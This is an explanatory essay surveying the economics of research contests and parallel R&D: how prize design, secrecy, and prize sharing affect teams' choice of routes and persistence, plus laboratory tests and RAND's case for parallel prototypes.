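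Now suppose the sponsor offers a single prize of 100, which the teams split if both succeed. If one team is on A, the other expects 0.5 × 50 = 25 from joining it. On B, it has a 0.2 chance of succeeding alone and a 0.2 chance of succeeding alongside its rival, so it expects 20 + 10 = 30 and prefers B. The team on A then expects 40 and has no reason to move. The chance of at least one success rises to 70 percent. Paying the whole 100 to the first team to succeed has the same effect if the two teams are equally fast.

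A flat payment doesn't affect a team's choice of route, just as it doesn't affect the choice between the safe method and the gamble, because the team receives it either way.

The 70 percent chance of success assumes that one team knows which route the other has chosen. If they choose at the same time, each picks A with probability 0.8 in the symmetric equilibrium. They then take different routes only 32 percent of the time, and the chance of success falls to 56 percent. A sponsor could avoid much of this loss by publishing each team's route when it registers.

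The incentive to try different routes also depends on the sponsor paying nothing if both teams fail. If a tournament instead always paid 100 to the better entry and settled ties by lot, a team on B would beat a rival on A 45 percent of the time, while a team on A would beat that rival half the time, so both would choose A. Trying a different route would still make it more likely that at least one team succeeds, but it would not increase the total prize money, which would always be 100.

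Even a prize for success does not always separate the teams. If A succeeds with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.25, a team expects 30 from joining its rival on A and only 17.5 from B. Both stay on A, although splitting up would raise the chance of success from 60 to 70 percent. In general, if the routes succeed with probabilities a and b, the second team chooses the weaker route only when

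b > a / (2 − a).

With a = 0.6, B would need a success rate of at least 43 percent.

A team will switch to route B once route A is crowded enough. When five teams share A, each expects only 12, and one of them could expect 13 by switching. Once it switches, the sponsor has its 70 percent chance, but it needed five teams to cover two routes.

### Why competitors stay too close together

In the two-team case with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.25, a team that moved from A to B would lose 12.5. Its rival would gain 22.5, because it would no longer share the prize every time A succeeded. The gain is larger than the loss, but the team deciding whether to move would receive none of it.

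*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) shows that this problem extends beyond the example. In its model, two firms each choose a project on a line, and projects that are closer together have more strongly correlated results. Society uses only the better result, and the firm that produces it receives its full value. Projects towards the ends of the line are unusual and cost more. In equilibrium, the firms choose projects that are too similar.

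They obtain the same result when research either succeeds or fails and all projects cost the same, but unusual projects are less likely to work. Suppose the line is one unit long, and the chance of success is 50 percent in the middle and falls with the square of the distance from the middle, reaching zero at the ends. By their formulas, the chance of at least one success is 50 percent if two firms both stay in the middle. Firms that split the prize when both succeed settle about 0.08 apart, which raises the chance to 51.7 percent. The best distance is about 0.25, which would raise it to 53.1 percent. Competition therefore produces some variety here and a little over half of the possible improvement.

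The bias arises when a team must take a less promising route to differ from its rival. If routes A and B were equally promising, a team would choose the one its rival had left free, which is also what the sponsor wants. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, also let firms competing for a patent choose how closely their results are correlated, and find that neither firms nor society care about correlation as such. In the market that *The road not taken* models, more intense competition among firms even increases the variety of projects and reduces duplication.

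Dasgupta and Maskin see value in parallel research, because several different attempts insure society against the failure of any one. They criticize earlier models, including one by the economist Glenn Loury, for assuming that the risks of different research strategies were independent. Models with that assumption can't be used to study whether competitors choose the same strategy. In their view, academics "work on projects which are far too similar!"

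### Paying for a clear lead

Letina and Schmutzler ask how a sponsor could get more variety. In their model, nobody knows the ideal approach, and an entry's quality falls with its distance from that ideal. Two teams with similar approaches therefore get similar results, so teams choose how correlated their results are when they choose their approaches, as in Dasgupta and Maskin's model.

Suppose approaches lie on a line from 0 to 100, the ideal is equally likely to be anywhere on it, and an entry loses one point of quality for each step away from the ideal. The best positions for two teams are 25 and 75, where the better entry falls short by 12.5 points on average. If both teams are at 50, the average shortfall is 25 points.

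If the better entry wins a fixed prize, both teams end up at 50. A team at 25 with a rival at 75 wins half the time. If it moves to 35, it wins whenever the ideal is below 55. Each team can gain by moving closer to the other until they meet.

Their solution is a bonus tournament. The sponsor sets a high and a low price, and each team asks for one of them after seeing the other's results. The sponsor then buys the entry with the highest quality minus price. If the prices are 50 and 0, a team can win at the high price only when its entry is at least 50 points better. The team at 25 leads by that much whenever the ideal is below 25. If it moved to 35, its lead could never exceed 40, so it would never collect the bonus. If it moved to 15, it would collect only when the ideal was below 20, so it stays at 25. No court has to measure the lead, because the sponsor benefits from paying the high price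 when the better entry is worth the extra money.

Each team expects 12.5 from this contest. If the work costs more than that, the sponsor has to subsidize both teams. But in this example the second team improves the expected best result by 12.5, so a sponsor who could rely on one team to do good work would not want to pay for another at more than that. If the work costs less, the sponsor may choose less variety. At a cost of 8, it could set the bonus at 20, which supports approaches at 40 and 60. The expected best result is then 4.5 points worse, but the sponsor pays 9 less.

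Letina and Schmutzler find that if teams could collect the subsidy and do nothing, a positive low price can replace the subsidy up to a point, because a team has to win to receive that price. If research is expensive enough, no contest of the type they consider produces any variety.

With more than three teams, a fixed prize produces some variety, but too little. Adding a second prize does not help, because for every equilibrium with two prizes, the paper finds one with a single prize that has less duplication and leaves the buyer better off. A sponsor who wants different routes therefore has another reason not to split the money among the top ranks.

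The sponsor could solve the problem with routes A and B by using a cruder version of the bonus, which pays 100 only if exactly one team succeeds. If its rival took A, a team would earn nothing by also taking A, but would expect 0.25 × 0.4 × 100 = 10 by taking B. However, two successful teams would gain by hiding one success and sharing the 100. Letina and Schmutzler know of no contest that uses their kind of bonus, so its practical value is untested.

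Real teams may also need less encouragement to try different approaches than the teams in these models, which bunch in the middle because they agree on which approaches are promising. If teams disagreed, even a fixed prize would produce some variety, as Letina and Schmutzler acknowledge. A sponsor may therefore get more from inviting people with different views than from adjusting the prizes.

### When even independent attempts are wasteful

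Teams can duplicate too much work even if their attempts are independent. In Loury (1979), *Market Structure and Innovation*, identical firms race for one reward. The more a firm invests, the sooner it is likely to finish, and the firms' completion dates are independent. A firm that invests more makes its rivals less likely to win, but it ignores their loss. Each firm therefore spends too much, and too many firms enter.

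A simplified version fixes each firm's spending. Suppose each firm pays 10 to enter and then has a constant chance of finishing, at a rate of 0.1 a year. The first to finish earns 100, which is also the innovation's value to society, and everyone discounts the future at 10 percent a year.

| Firms | Average wait for the first success | Value today of the success | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
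| 1 | 10 years | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 2 | 5 years | 67 | 20 | 47 |
| 3 | 3.3 years | 75 | 30 | 45 |
| 9 | 1.1 years | 90 | 90 | 0 |

Two firms are best for society, but nine enter because each still expects to win 10, which covers its cost. Each extra firm brings the first success forward a little, and most of its expected winnings come out of the other firms' winnings. Ozdenoren and Erkurt find that two teams are best when search is unlimited, and they connect this finding to Loury's conclusion. Their model also assumes that attempts are independent.

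The waste is worse if the firms all take the same route. Suppose they finish on the same day and split the reward. Five firms would then enter and spend a total of 50 on a success worth 50 today. Any one of them could have delivered it for 10.

A sponsor, unlike a market, can limit entry by offering less than the result is worth. In the independent case, a prize of 30 would attract exactly two firms. But cutting the prize can also reduce variety. In the example with routes A and B, B became attractive only once five teams were on A, so a sponsor who reduced the field to two would lose the team on B.

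### Credit for the first discoverer

Scientists compete under a rule much like winner-take-all. The first to make a discovery gets the credit, and anyone who makes it later gets little or none, even if the race was close. Philosophers of science call this the priority rule, and some defend it because it spreads researchers over different approaches.

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule and can use either of two methods. A method's chance of success rises as more people use it but levels off at a ceiling, which reflects how good the method is. One of Kitcher's formulas for the chance that n people succeed is

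p × (1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is the ceiling and k measures how quickly extra people help.

Suppose there are 20 chemists, the two methods have ceilings of 0.5 and 0.3, and k is 0.5, so that nine people bring a method to 99 percent of its ceiling. If the chemists care only about using the better method, they all choose it, and the community has a 50 percent chance of success. If they instead want a prize that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win, crowding on the better method lowers each person's chance of winning, so some choose the other. Under Kitcher's conditions, 13 settle on the better method and 7 on the other, which raises the community's chance of success to 79.0 percent. The best possible division, 11 and 9, gives 79.5 percent.

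Diversity looks especially valuable in these figures because Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed. If they were independent, the 13–7 division would give about 64 percent. Kitcher expects the general conclusions to hold without the assumption, which mainly simplifies the algebra.

The prize works less well when a method needs a critical mass of people. Suppose 40 chemists face the same two ceilings, and a method needs ten people to reach its ceiling and achieves little with one or two. If all 40 are on the better method, each has a 1.25 percent chance of the prize. By another of Kitcher's formulas, a chemist who left to work alone on the other method would have only a 0.84 percent chance, so nobody leaves. If ten left together, each would have a 3 percent chance. Kitcher concludes that laboratory directors who can take their staff with them may help a community to explore.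 The example also suggests that a few large teams may spread across methods more readily than many small ones.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Strevens defends the priority rule as a way of allocating researchers, arguing that it suits science because a second success usually adds little to the benefit of the first. The same is true for a sponsor who needs only one working result. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens, 2013) examines how the rule might fall short.

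The main objection, made by Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, is that Kitcher and Strevens assume scientists know how many people are working on each project and how its chance of success depends on that number. Muldoon and Weisberg tested the first assumption by simulating 500 scientists who chose between two projects. Both projects had the same reward and the same maximum chance of success, but one needed more people to reach that maximum. Each scientist could see only colleagues within a certain distance, and expected a reward in proportion to how much they would add to a project's chance of success.

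When the scientists could see everyone, they divided themselves well. When they could see about 37 percent of the area, most worked on the easier project, which was far too many for a community of that size. When they could see less than about 13 percent, nobody worked on the harder one. Scientists who see few colleagues on the easier project all mistakenly think it still needs help.

The simulation rewarded marginal contributions instead of giving the whole reward to whoever succeeded first, so it tests the priority rule only indirectly. Muldoon and Weisberg also accept that researchers in a small field may know what everyone else is doing, as they did in the search for the structure of DNA. A contest with five teams is closer to that case than to a community of 500, especially if the sponsor announces the teams' routes.

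Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, raises a different objection. The defence of the priority rule assumes that reported discoveries are real, yet the rule discourages the replications that would test this. If the first result may be wrong, a second team that reaches it independently provides useful evidence, but a prize for only the first success pays that team nothing. This problem matters less to a sponsor who can test a working prototype than to one who must judge a scientific claim.

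## Sharing the prize when nobody knows whether the goal is possible

When several teams take the same route, a team that sees a rival fail has more reason to doubt that the goal can be reached, and it may give up while the sponsor still wants it to keep trying. Brütt (2025), in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, describes the same discouragement among people working together. A sponsor could try to prevent it by keeping results secret until the deadline, but Halac and colleagues find that secrecy helps only if the sponsor also shares the prize among all the teams that succeed.

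### How a rival's failure discourages a team

The simplest model has two teams and two periods. Suppose the goal is possible with probability 0.5. If it is, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, independently of the others. If it is not, every attempt fails. Each team can make one attempt per period, at a cost of 9, and stops once it has succeeded. The prize is 100, and the sponsor needs only one success.

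Both teams try in the first period. Under winner-take-all, they split the prize if both succeed at once. A team that succeeds expects to receive 75, because its rival also succeeds half the time. The first attempt is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 75 = 18.75, about twice its cost.

Now suppose a team's first attempt fails. From its own failure alone, it would lower the chance that the goal is possible from 50 to 33 percent. If it learns that its rival failed too, the chance drops to 20 percent. In general, if the goal is possible with probability p and an attempt then succeeds with probability s, two failures reduce the chance to

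p₁ = p(1 − s)² / [p(1 − s)² + 1 − p].

### Four ways to run the contest

The sponsor can announce or hide first-period results, and can use winner-take-all or equal sharing. These choices give four contests, which differ in how much a second attempt is worth to a team that has failed once.

When results are public and the winner takes the whole prize, a team stops if its rival has already won. If both have failed, a second attempt is worth an expected 0.2 × 0.5 × 75 = 7.5, which is less than its cost.

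With public results and equal sharing, a second attempt after two failures is still worth 7.5. If the rival has succeeded, the team knows that the goal is possible and tries to match the rival, because it can expect 0.5 × 50 = 25 from the attempt. Sharing therefore adds effort only when the sponsor already has its result and has no use for another attempt.

When results are hidden and the winner takes the whole prize, the team has to allow for a one-in-six chance that its rival has already won. A second attempt is therefore worth only 5/6 × 7.5 = 6.25. The team can win only if the rival failed, and in that case the goal is just 20 percent likely to be possible, so hiding the rival's failure doesn't make the team more hopeful about winning.

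With hidden results and equal sharing, the team can still earn a share of the prize after a rival succeeds. In the one case in six where the rival has succeeded, the goal is certainly possible and a second attempt is worth 25. This adds 4.2 to the 6.25, making the total 10.4, so the team tries again.

The table gives the general conditions. W is the prize, R = W(1 − s/2) is the expected payment to a team that succeeds while its rival is also trying, and f is the chance that a team's rival failed, given that the team failed. Both teams make a second attempt only if the value shown is at least the cost.

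| Contest | Value of a second attempt | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Public, winner-take-all | p₁sR if the rival failed, otherwise nothing | 7.5 or 0 |
| Public, equal sharing | p₁sR if the rival failed, otherwise sW/2 | 7.5 or 25 |
| Hidden, winner-take-all | f × p₁sR | 6.25 |
| Hidden, equal sharing | f × p₁sR + (1 − f) × sW/2 | 10.4 |

Only hidden equal sharing keeps both teams working after they have both failed. Continuing for a second period raises the chance of at least one success from 0.5 × (1 − 0.5²) = 37.5 percent to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁴) = 46.9 percent.

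At a cost of 9, this comparison slightly understates the chance of success in the public contests. If one team stops, the other could expect 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 from trying alone, so it would continue, and the chance of success would be 43.8 percent. If the teams cannot agree on who continues, each does so 40 percent of the time in the symmetric equilibrium, and the chance is 42 percent. Hidden equal sharing is still the best of the four, and if an attempt costs between 10 and 10.4, it raises the chance of success by the full amount, from 37.5 to 46.9 percent.

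Hiding results and sharing the prize equally also reduces the prize the sponsor needs to keep both teams working after two failures. The sponsor needs 86.4 under this design, compared with 120 with public results and 144 with hidden results and winner-take-all.

### Secrecy and sharing work only together

The sponsor cares about a team's second attempt only if both teams' first attempts failed. Announcing those failures would not make the teams more optimistic, so the sponsor has to leave them unsure whether anyone has succeeded. Under hidden equal sharing, a team keeps trying partly because its rival may already have succeeded, which would prove that the goal is possible. This encourages the team only if it would still be paid for succeeding after its rival. A flat payment would not encourage the team in this way, because the team would be paid even if it failed.

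Hidden equal sharing raises total spending from 18 to 31.5 compared with stopping after one period. Most of the increase goes on attempts that could still produce the first success, but some is duplication. On average, the two teams together make a quarter of an attempt after one of them has succeeded, at a cost of 2.25. A government that counts the teams' costs would prefer hidden equal sharing to stopping after one period only if a success were worth more than 144. Halac and colleagues argue that the value of a medical or scientific discovery may well exceed the available prize by enough to justify the duplication.

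### When public winner-take-all is better

Hidden equal sharing cannot help if a team that knew the goal was possible would still not try for half the prize. Suppose the goal is possible with probability 0.95 and an attempt costs 30. After two failures, the teams still put the chance that it is possible at 83 percent under public winner-take-all, and a second attempt is worth 31.0, enough to keep both working. Under hidden equal sharing, a second attempt is worth only 28.3, too little to keep both working, because the chance of having to share lowers a team's expected reward by more than secrecy raises it by keeping the team more optimistic.

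If everyone knows the goal is possible, teams learn nothing about feasibility from a rival's failure, so the sponsor gains nothing by hiding it. Halac and colleagues point out that the same is true if the teams' approaches have nothing in common. A sponsor who has persuaded teams to take independent routes therefore has less reason to hide their results.

In the full model, any number of teams work continuously and can stop at any time. Suppose a team working on a possible goal succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a month and its work costs 9 a month, with the same prize and prior probability as before. Under public winner-take-all, every team stops once the chance that the goal is possible falls to 18 percent. With more teams, that happens sooner but after the same total amount of work, so the overall chance of success is 39.0 percent however many enter. Hidden equal sharing raises the chance of success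 to 43.5 percent with two teams, 44.8 percent with three and 45.6 percent with five.

Adding teams does not always help under hidden equal sharing. In one of the paper's examples, the goal is 95 percent likely to be possible, and the chance of success is highest with three teams. It falls with more teams because each team expects to share the prize with too many others.

A sponsor with many teams can reveal a little more. In the monthly example, a team that knows the goal is possible expects 0.5 × 100/5 = 10 from another month's work if it would share the prize with four others, but only 8.3 if it would share with five. With eight teams, the sponsor should therefore say nothing until five have succeeded, then announce it, and all the teams then stop. Halac and colleagues prove that this kind of announcement, with equal sharing, is best among all contests in which an earlier success never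 earns less than a later one and the sponsor follows a fixed disclosure rule that tells every team the same thing. If a month's work costs more than 25, the expected return from an even chance of winning half the prize, the sponsor should announce the first success, which makes the contest public winner-take-all.

### A laboratory test of the four contests

Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, tested the two-period model on 56 people at the University of Alaska Anchorage. Each attempt was a draw from a bag of 20 poker chips, and a green chip meant success. There was a 20 percent chance that the bag held only black chips. Otherwise it held a known number of green chips, which the researchers varied so that a draw succeeded 5, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the time. The prize was $40, and subjects received $6 for each draw they chose not to make.

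Every subject made choices for all four contests. They first said whether they would draw again after a failure, and could then withdraw from any contest altogether. Nobody saw a result until all the choices were made, and the researchers paid for one choice picked at random.

The table compares the two contests that theory favours. The predicted values, calculated from the model's conditions, show how much a second draw is worth to a subject who is indifferent to risk. The draw costs $6. The last column shows how much more often subjects chose to draw again under hidden equal sharing than under the other contest.

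| Chance a draw succeeds, if the bag has green chips | Value under public winner-take-all, both failed | Value under hidden equal sharing | Observed difference in willingness to draw again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $6.06 | $5.86 | +4 points |
| 50% | $7.50 | $8.33 | +7 points |
| 75% | $3.75 | $7.97 | +60 points |

Hidden equal sharing did clearly better than public winner-take-all at 75 percent, as predicted. Seeing a rival fail is especially discouraging in that case, because two failures are unlikely if the bag has that many green chips. At 25 percent, public winner-take-all was predicted to do better, but there was no statistically significant difference between the two contests. This is weak evidence against the theory, because the prediction depends on subjects noticing that one draw is worth 6 cents more than it costs and the other 14 cents less.

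The results for the other two contests are mixed, but two findings agree with the theory. With public results and equal sharing, subjects duplicated a rival's success. At a 75 percent success rate per draw, they were 59 percentage points more likely to draw again after a rival had succeeded than after a rival had failed. With hidden results, they drew again more often under equal sharing than under winner-take-all, by 14 points at a 50 percent success rate and 16 points at 75 percent.

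The clearest departure from prediction came under winner-take-all. Hiding results should have made second draws less common, but at 75 percent it raised their rate by 43 points. A second draw was worth only $2.34 on average in the hidden contest, mainly because the rival would probably have won already if the bag contained green chips. A subject who overlooked the rival and considered only their own failed first draw would have valued a second at $9.38. Deck and Kimbrough leave the reason open, but the result suggests that secrecy may help even a sponsor who does not share the prize.

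Subjects were also too willing to start. About two-thirds entered when a draw had only a 5 percent chance of success, although in theory nobody should have. However, *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation*, a Purdue University dissertation, describes an experiment in which both individuals and groups gave up sooner than predicted, and finds that risk aversion and mistaken updating of beliefs are unlikely to explain this.

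### A test with real puzzles

In *Information Provision in Dynamic Contests*, Mostagir, Chen and Yeckehzaare used puzzles instead of poker chips, which have known odds and require no skill. They recruited 360 students, grouped them by skill and ran 528 contests between pairs. Each puzzle listed items with different weights and values, and asked for a selection that stayed within a knapsack's weight limit and reached a target value. Subjects who could not find such a selection had no easy way to tell whether one existed.

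Students competed to solve two puzzles in sequence, and the first to finish both won $5. The first puzzle had a 0, 20 or 40 percent chance of being impossible, and the students knew which. The second always had a solution. A student could quit while the contest was still running and solve an easier puzzle alone for $1, but lost that chance if the rival finished first.

The experiment compared three rules for what students learned about a rival's progress. In "Daylight", they learned immediately when the rival finished the first puzzle or quit. In "Darkness", they learned nothing unless the rival won. In the "Silent Period", they learned the rival's status once, at a time announced in advance. All the contests were winner-take-all, so the experiment tests disclosure but not sharing the prize.

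When the first puzzle was certain to have a solution, Daylight increased quitting by 17 percentage points compared with Darkness, and 96 percent of those who quit under Daylight were behind. The next table covers the 106 contests in which students thought there was a 40 percent chance that the puzzle was impossible, but it did have a solution.

| Change compared with Darkness | Daylight | Silent Period |
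|---|---|---|
| A student quits the first puzzle | no change | −18 points |
| At least one student solves it | +12 points | +15 points |
| Both solve it, if at least one does | −29 points | +15 points (not significant) |

The Silent Period did best overall. Students had a reason to stay until the announcement, and those who were behind did not yet know it. The rule worked better when the announcement came around the time that half to three-fifths of the faster students had finished in earlier Darkness contests, and more students quit when it came later. When the puzzle had a 20 percent chance of being impossible, the three rules gave broadly similar results. The advantages at 40 percent are less certain than they look, because they are statistically significant only at the 10 percent level after correction for multiple comparisons.

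The theory behind the experiment comes from *Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir. It correctly favours a silent period when doubt is high, but the experiment's other results contradict it. The theory predicts that at least one success is more likely under Darkness than under Daylight, because students who can see that a rival is also stuck should lose hope faster, but Daylight did slightly better. It also predicts that a rival's progress will encourage students who are behind, by proving that the puzzle has a solution, but in the experiment it led those students to drop out.

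Mostagir and colleagues suggest that students took a rival's progress as a sign of greater skill. The prize was also modest, and the second puzzle was no longer than the first, which left little time to catch up. In Daylight, students seemed reluctant to quit while they could see their rival still working. This may explain why observing a rival was less discouraging than in Deck and Kimbrough's experiment. Subjects there knew that the rival had tried and failed, while students in Daylight knew only that the rival had not finished yet and still thought it worth continuing.

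Public information can reduce effort even when everyone knows the goal is possible. In *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022) show that a leaderboard can reduce both the number of draws and the expected winning result in a contest with a fixed deadline and costly draws. Their experiment largely supports this.

Secrecy can reduce what losers earn. In the puzzle contests that someone won, losers earned about $0.68 a minute under Daylight but only $0.27 under Darkness. They earned more under Daylight because students who knew they were behind could leave and take the $1 puzzle. A sponsor who keeps teams from knowing they are behind may find it harder to attract them next time.

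### Sharing in cycles

*Optimal Feedback in Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues, 2021) combines equal sharing with regular announcements. The sponsor sets a provisional deadline. If any teams have succeeded by then, they split the prize equally and the contest ends. If none has, the sponsor says so and starts another cycle of the same length. Each team learns of its own success immediately but hears nothing about its rivals during a cycle.

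Suppose five teams compete for a prize of 100. Each team succeeds at a rate of 0.5 a month while working, and work costs each team 20 a month. A team is willing to work if it expects at least 40 for a success, since 0.5 × 40 = 20. As a cycle gets longer, more rivals are likely to have succeeded by its end, so the expected share falls. It reaches 40 when the cycle lasts 1.31 months. The teams then put in five team-months of work on average, which costs them 100, the whole prize. Under public winner-take-all, they stop at the first success, after an average of two team-months, and keep 60 as rent.

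The cyclical contest produces the most total effort of any design in this model, which suits a sponsor who can use several successes. Netflix was arguably such a sponsor, since Ely and colleagues note that it ended up combining two methods less accurate than the winner's. They acknowledge that winner-take-all does just as well for a sponsor who wants only the first success. In their model everyone knows that the goal is possible, so somebody eventually succeeds under either scheme. If the goal might be impossible, each announcement that nobody had succeeded would bring back the discouragement that Halac and colleagues' sponsor tries to prevent.

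Later versions of the contest end differently. In the published paper, Ely, Georgiadis and colleagues (2023) show that the sponsor gets the maximum effort fastest by waiting for a set number of successes and then starting a countdown, which gives the remaining teams one last chance. *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026) proposes a contest that resembles a raffle, in which teams that succeed early get more tickets. The sponsor reveals nothing at first and later announces each success as it happens.

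### Keeping results secret

Halac and colleagues recommend winner-take-all when successes can't be hidden from rivals. In the Google Lunar X Prize, which offered $30 million for landing a private spacecraft on the Moon, rivals would have noticed a landing or a crash.

Even when teams work in private, a successful team might want to tell its rivals, hoping that they will give up and leave it the whole prize. In the two-team example, the news would make a rival more eager to continue, because a rival that has failed once values a second attempt at 10.4 if it knows nothing and at 25 if it knows that the other team has succeeded. The temptation to tell is stronger in the cyclical contest, where nobody doubts that the goal is possible and a rival's success only reduces the share available. Ely and colleagues reply that rivals would have no reason to believe the claim. To prove it, a team might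 have to reveal its solution, which the others could then copy to claim a share.

Copying is a danger in any contest that pays all successful teams equally. A team with a solution could pass it to an ally so that together they collect two shares instead of one. The sponsor would have to check that successful entries were independent, which is harder than checking that they work.

The sponsor also has to keep its promise of silence until the deadline, even if a team succeeds on the first day. It cannot use the result openly until then, and the harm from the delay may outweigh the benefit of a higher chance of success. If teams do not trust the sponsor's announcements at all, Ely and colleagues find that the best design changes from a cyclical one to a single fixed deadline with no feedback, after which the successful teams share the prize equally.

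Military procurement sometimes comes close to these conditions. In 2007 the US Marine Corps invited firms to develop a new mine-resistant vehicle. Vehicles from five companies failed the initial tests, and the two remaining firms, BAE Systems and Ideal Innovations, both received orders. Firms in such procurements generally learn little about each other's progress before the evaluation, and each has its own reasons to keep its progress secret. Governments often split contracts to secure supply or maintain competition, but Halac and colleagues argue that the prospect of sharing a contract may also persuade firms to attempt an uncertain project.

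They draw a similar comparison with patents. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first inventor, even if someone else filed first. Inventors could delay filing and keep their work hidden, and when two claimed the same invention, they often settled by licensing it to each other. The present rule gives the patent to whoever files first, which makes successes public sooner and leaves less room for inventors to share the reward. The old rule may have kept more inventors working on doubtful projects, but it delayed the disclosures that let others build on an invention.

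## When independent attempts beat a central plan

In the contests described so far, each team decides whether to enter, which route to take and when to stop. A sponsor could instead act as a planner, choosing the teams, assigning their routes and moving money between them as results come in.

Choosing between independent teams and a central plan is different from choosing between several routes and one, though people often confuse the two. A single organisation can pursue many routes. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, reports that in 1934 DuPont synthesized 81 polyamide compounds in the search that led to nylon, and took five of them further. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* studies project managers who keep two or more approaches going until they can make a clear choice. Independent teams can also all end up on one route, as the two competing teams did when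 route A was much more promising than route B. Evidence that several routes are better than one therefore doesn't show that the teams should make their own decisions.

### How many teams a planner should fund

A planner who needs one success should add teams until the next one costs more than it is likely to contribute. The nth team makes a difference only if it succeeds and the other n − 1 all fail. If a success is worth V and each team succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the nth team adds

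V × p(1 − p)^(n−1).

With V = 100 and p = 0.2, the first six teams add 20, 16, 12.8, 10.2, 8.2 and 6.6 in expected value. If each team costs 8, the planner should fund five. They cost 40 in total and give a 67 percent chance of success.

The planner should fund fewer teams if they all depend on the same route. In the earlier example of a route with a 50 percent chance of working, the second team adds 12 and the third adds 7.2, so the planner should stop at two. If another independent route of the same kind exists, the planner should put two teams on each, which raises the chance of success from 32 to 54 percent.

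A prize can produce the same result as the five-team plan. A winner-take-all prize of 60 attracts exactly five teams. The sponsor then pays 40.3 on average, almost the same as the 40 it would spend on the plan, for the same 67 percent chance of success. A prize of 100 would attract eleven teams, because each ignores how much its entry reduces the others' expected winnings. When everyone knows the odds and the costs, and the sponsor can check that the teams it funds are working, the prize and the plan work about equally well. They differ significantly when the teams know things the planner does not, or when the planner can coordinate them in ways they could not manage alone.

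### Trying several routes while they are cheap

The classic argument for parallel routes comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends running several projects in the early, cheap stages of development and using the results to decide which to continue. The strategy is most attractive when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, when it is very uncertain which alternative is best, and when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system.

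Scherer presents a numerical example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft, and each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build. With probability 0.4, tests show that a design is good, and completing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, completing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build prototypes of several designs at once, but it completes only one design, choosing a good one if there is one.

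With one prototype, the expected total cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. A second prototype raises the chance of finding at least one good design from 40 to 64 percent, and lowers the expected total cost to $88 million and the expected time to 50.8 months. Because the expected savings exceed the cost of the second prototype, it is worth building even if the Air Force is in no hurry.

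Further prototypes save time but add to the cost, so the best number depends on how much delay costs. If each month of delay costs $1 million, completing a good design instead of a poor one saves $50 million in development and 30 months, or $80 million in all. By the planner's stopping rule, the second prototype is then worth $19.2 million, the third $11.5 million and the fourth $6.9 million. If each prototype costs $10 million, the Air Force should build three. If each costs $25 million, it should build only one, which is why Nelson's condition that prototypes be cheap matters.

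The strategy also requires the planner to learn enough before spending most of the money. *The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein, 1962) describes an extreme case in which a project costs $100 million and nobody can improve on the initial estimates without spending all of it. The planner then has to choose a project at the outset based on its expected value. The planner could still pay for a second complete project as insurance, but could not use early results to save money.

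Klein, also at RAND, drew on about fifty case studies, mainly of military projects, and concluded that development is largely a process of learning. Of six fighter aircraft, four ended up with different engines from those planned and three with different electronics. Only one kept both its planned technology and its planned role. Initial plans were therefore a poor guide, but this does not show that tests reveal the best design early. Most of the dozen radar programmes Klein's group examined spent several times as much money after the first full-scale test as before it.

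Sometimes it may be worth going beyond prototypes. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* suggests that a sponsor might fully develop several systems and compare their performance and production costs before awarding a production contract.

From this model, Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". But in the example, the Air Force decides how many prototypes to build and which design to complete. The example supports trying several designs, and would support it just as strongly if one firm built all the prototypes.

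### Parallel and successive trials

Scherer points out that Nelson compared only different numbers of simultaneous prototypes. The Air Force could also build one prototype, test it, and start another only if the design was poor. The next table compares these two approaches and a mixture of them. In every case, the Air Force completes a poor design if it finds no good one.

| Prototypes | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost plus $1 million a month |
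|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Up to three, one at a time | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |
| Two at once, then two more if both are poor | 83.7 | 51.1 | 134.8 |

Building as many as three prototypes one after another costs less than any of the parallel plans but takes longer. It is better than building two at once only if a month's delay costs less than about $510,000. The mixture is almost as fast as building two at once and costs $4.3 million less. If a month's delay costs $1 million, the mixture also beats Nelson's three simultaneous prototypes.

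Scherer's calculations show a similar advantage from mixing the two. In one, each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1 percent chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. The planner can run all the trials in the first year or spread them over several years, stopping after any year that produces a success. Each row below uses the most profitable number of trials for that schedule. The average number of trials run is calculated from Scherer's figures.

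| Years over which trials are spread | Planned trials | Average number run | Chance of success | Average duration (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 108 | 66% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 174 | 123 | 83% | 1.42 |
| 3 | 222 | 126 | 89% | 1.70 |
| 4 | 264 | 127 | 93% | 1.92 |

Going from one year to two raises the chance of success by 17 percentage points and increases profit substantially, while the planner runs only 15 more trials on average. Adding a third and fourth year makes much less difference. These results assume that the planner learns nothing from a failure except that it has not yet succeeded. If the planner can also use failures to choose the next trials, running trials in succession becomes more attractive.

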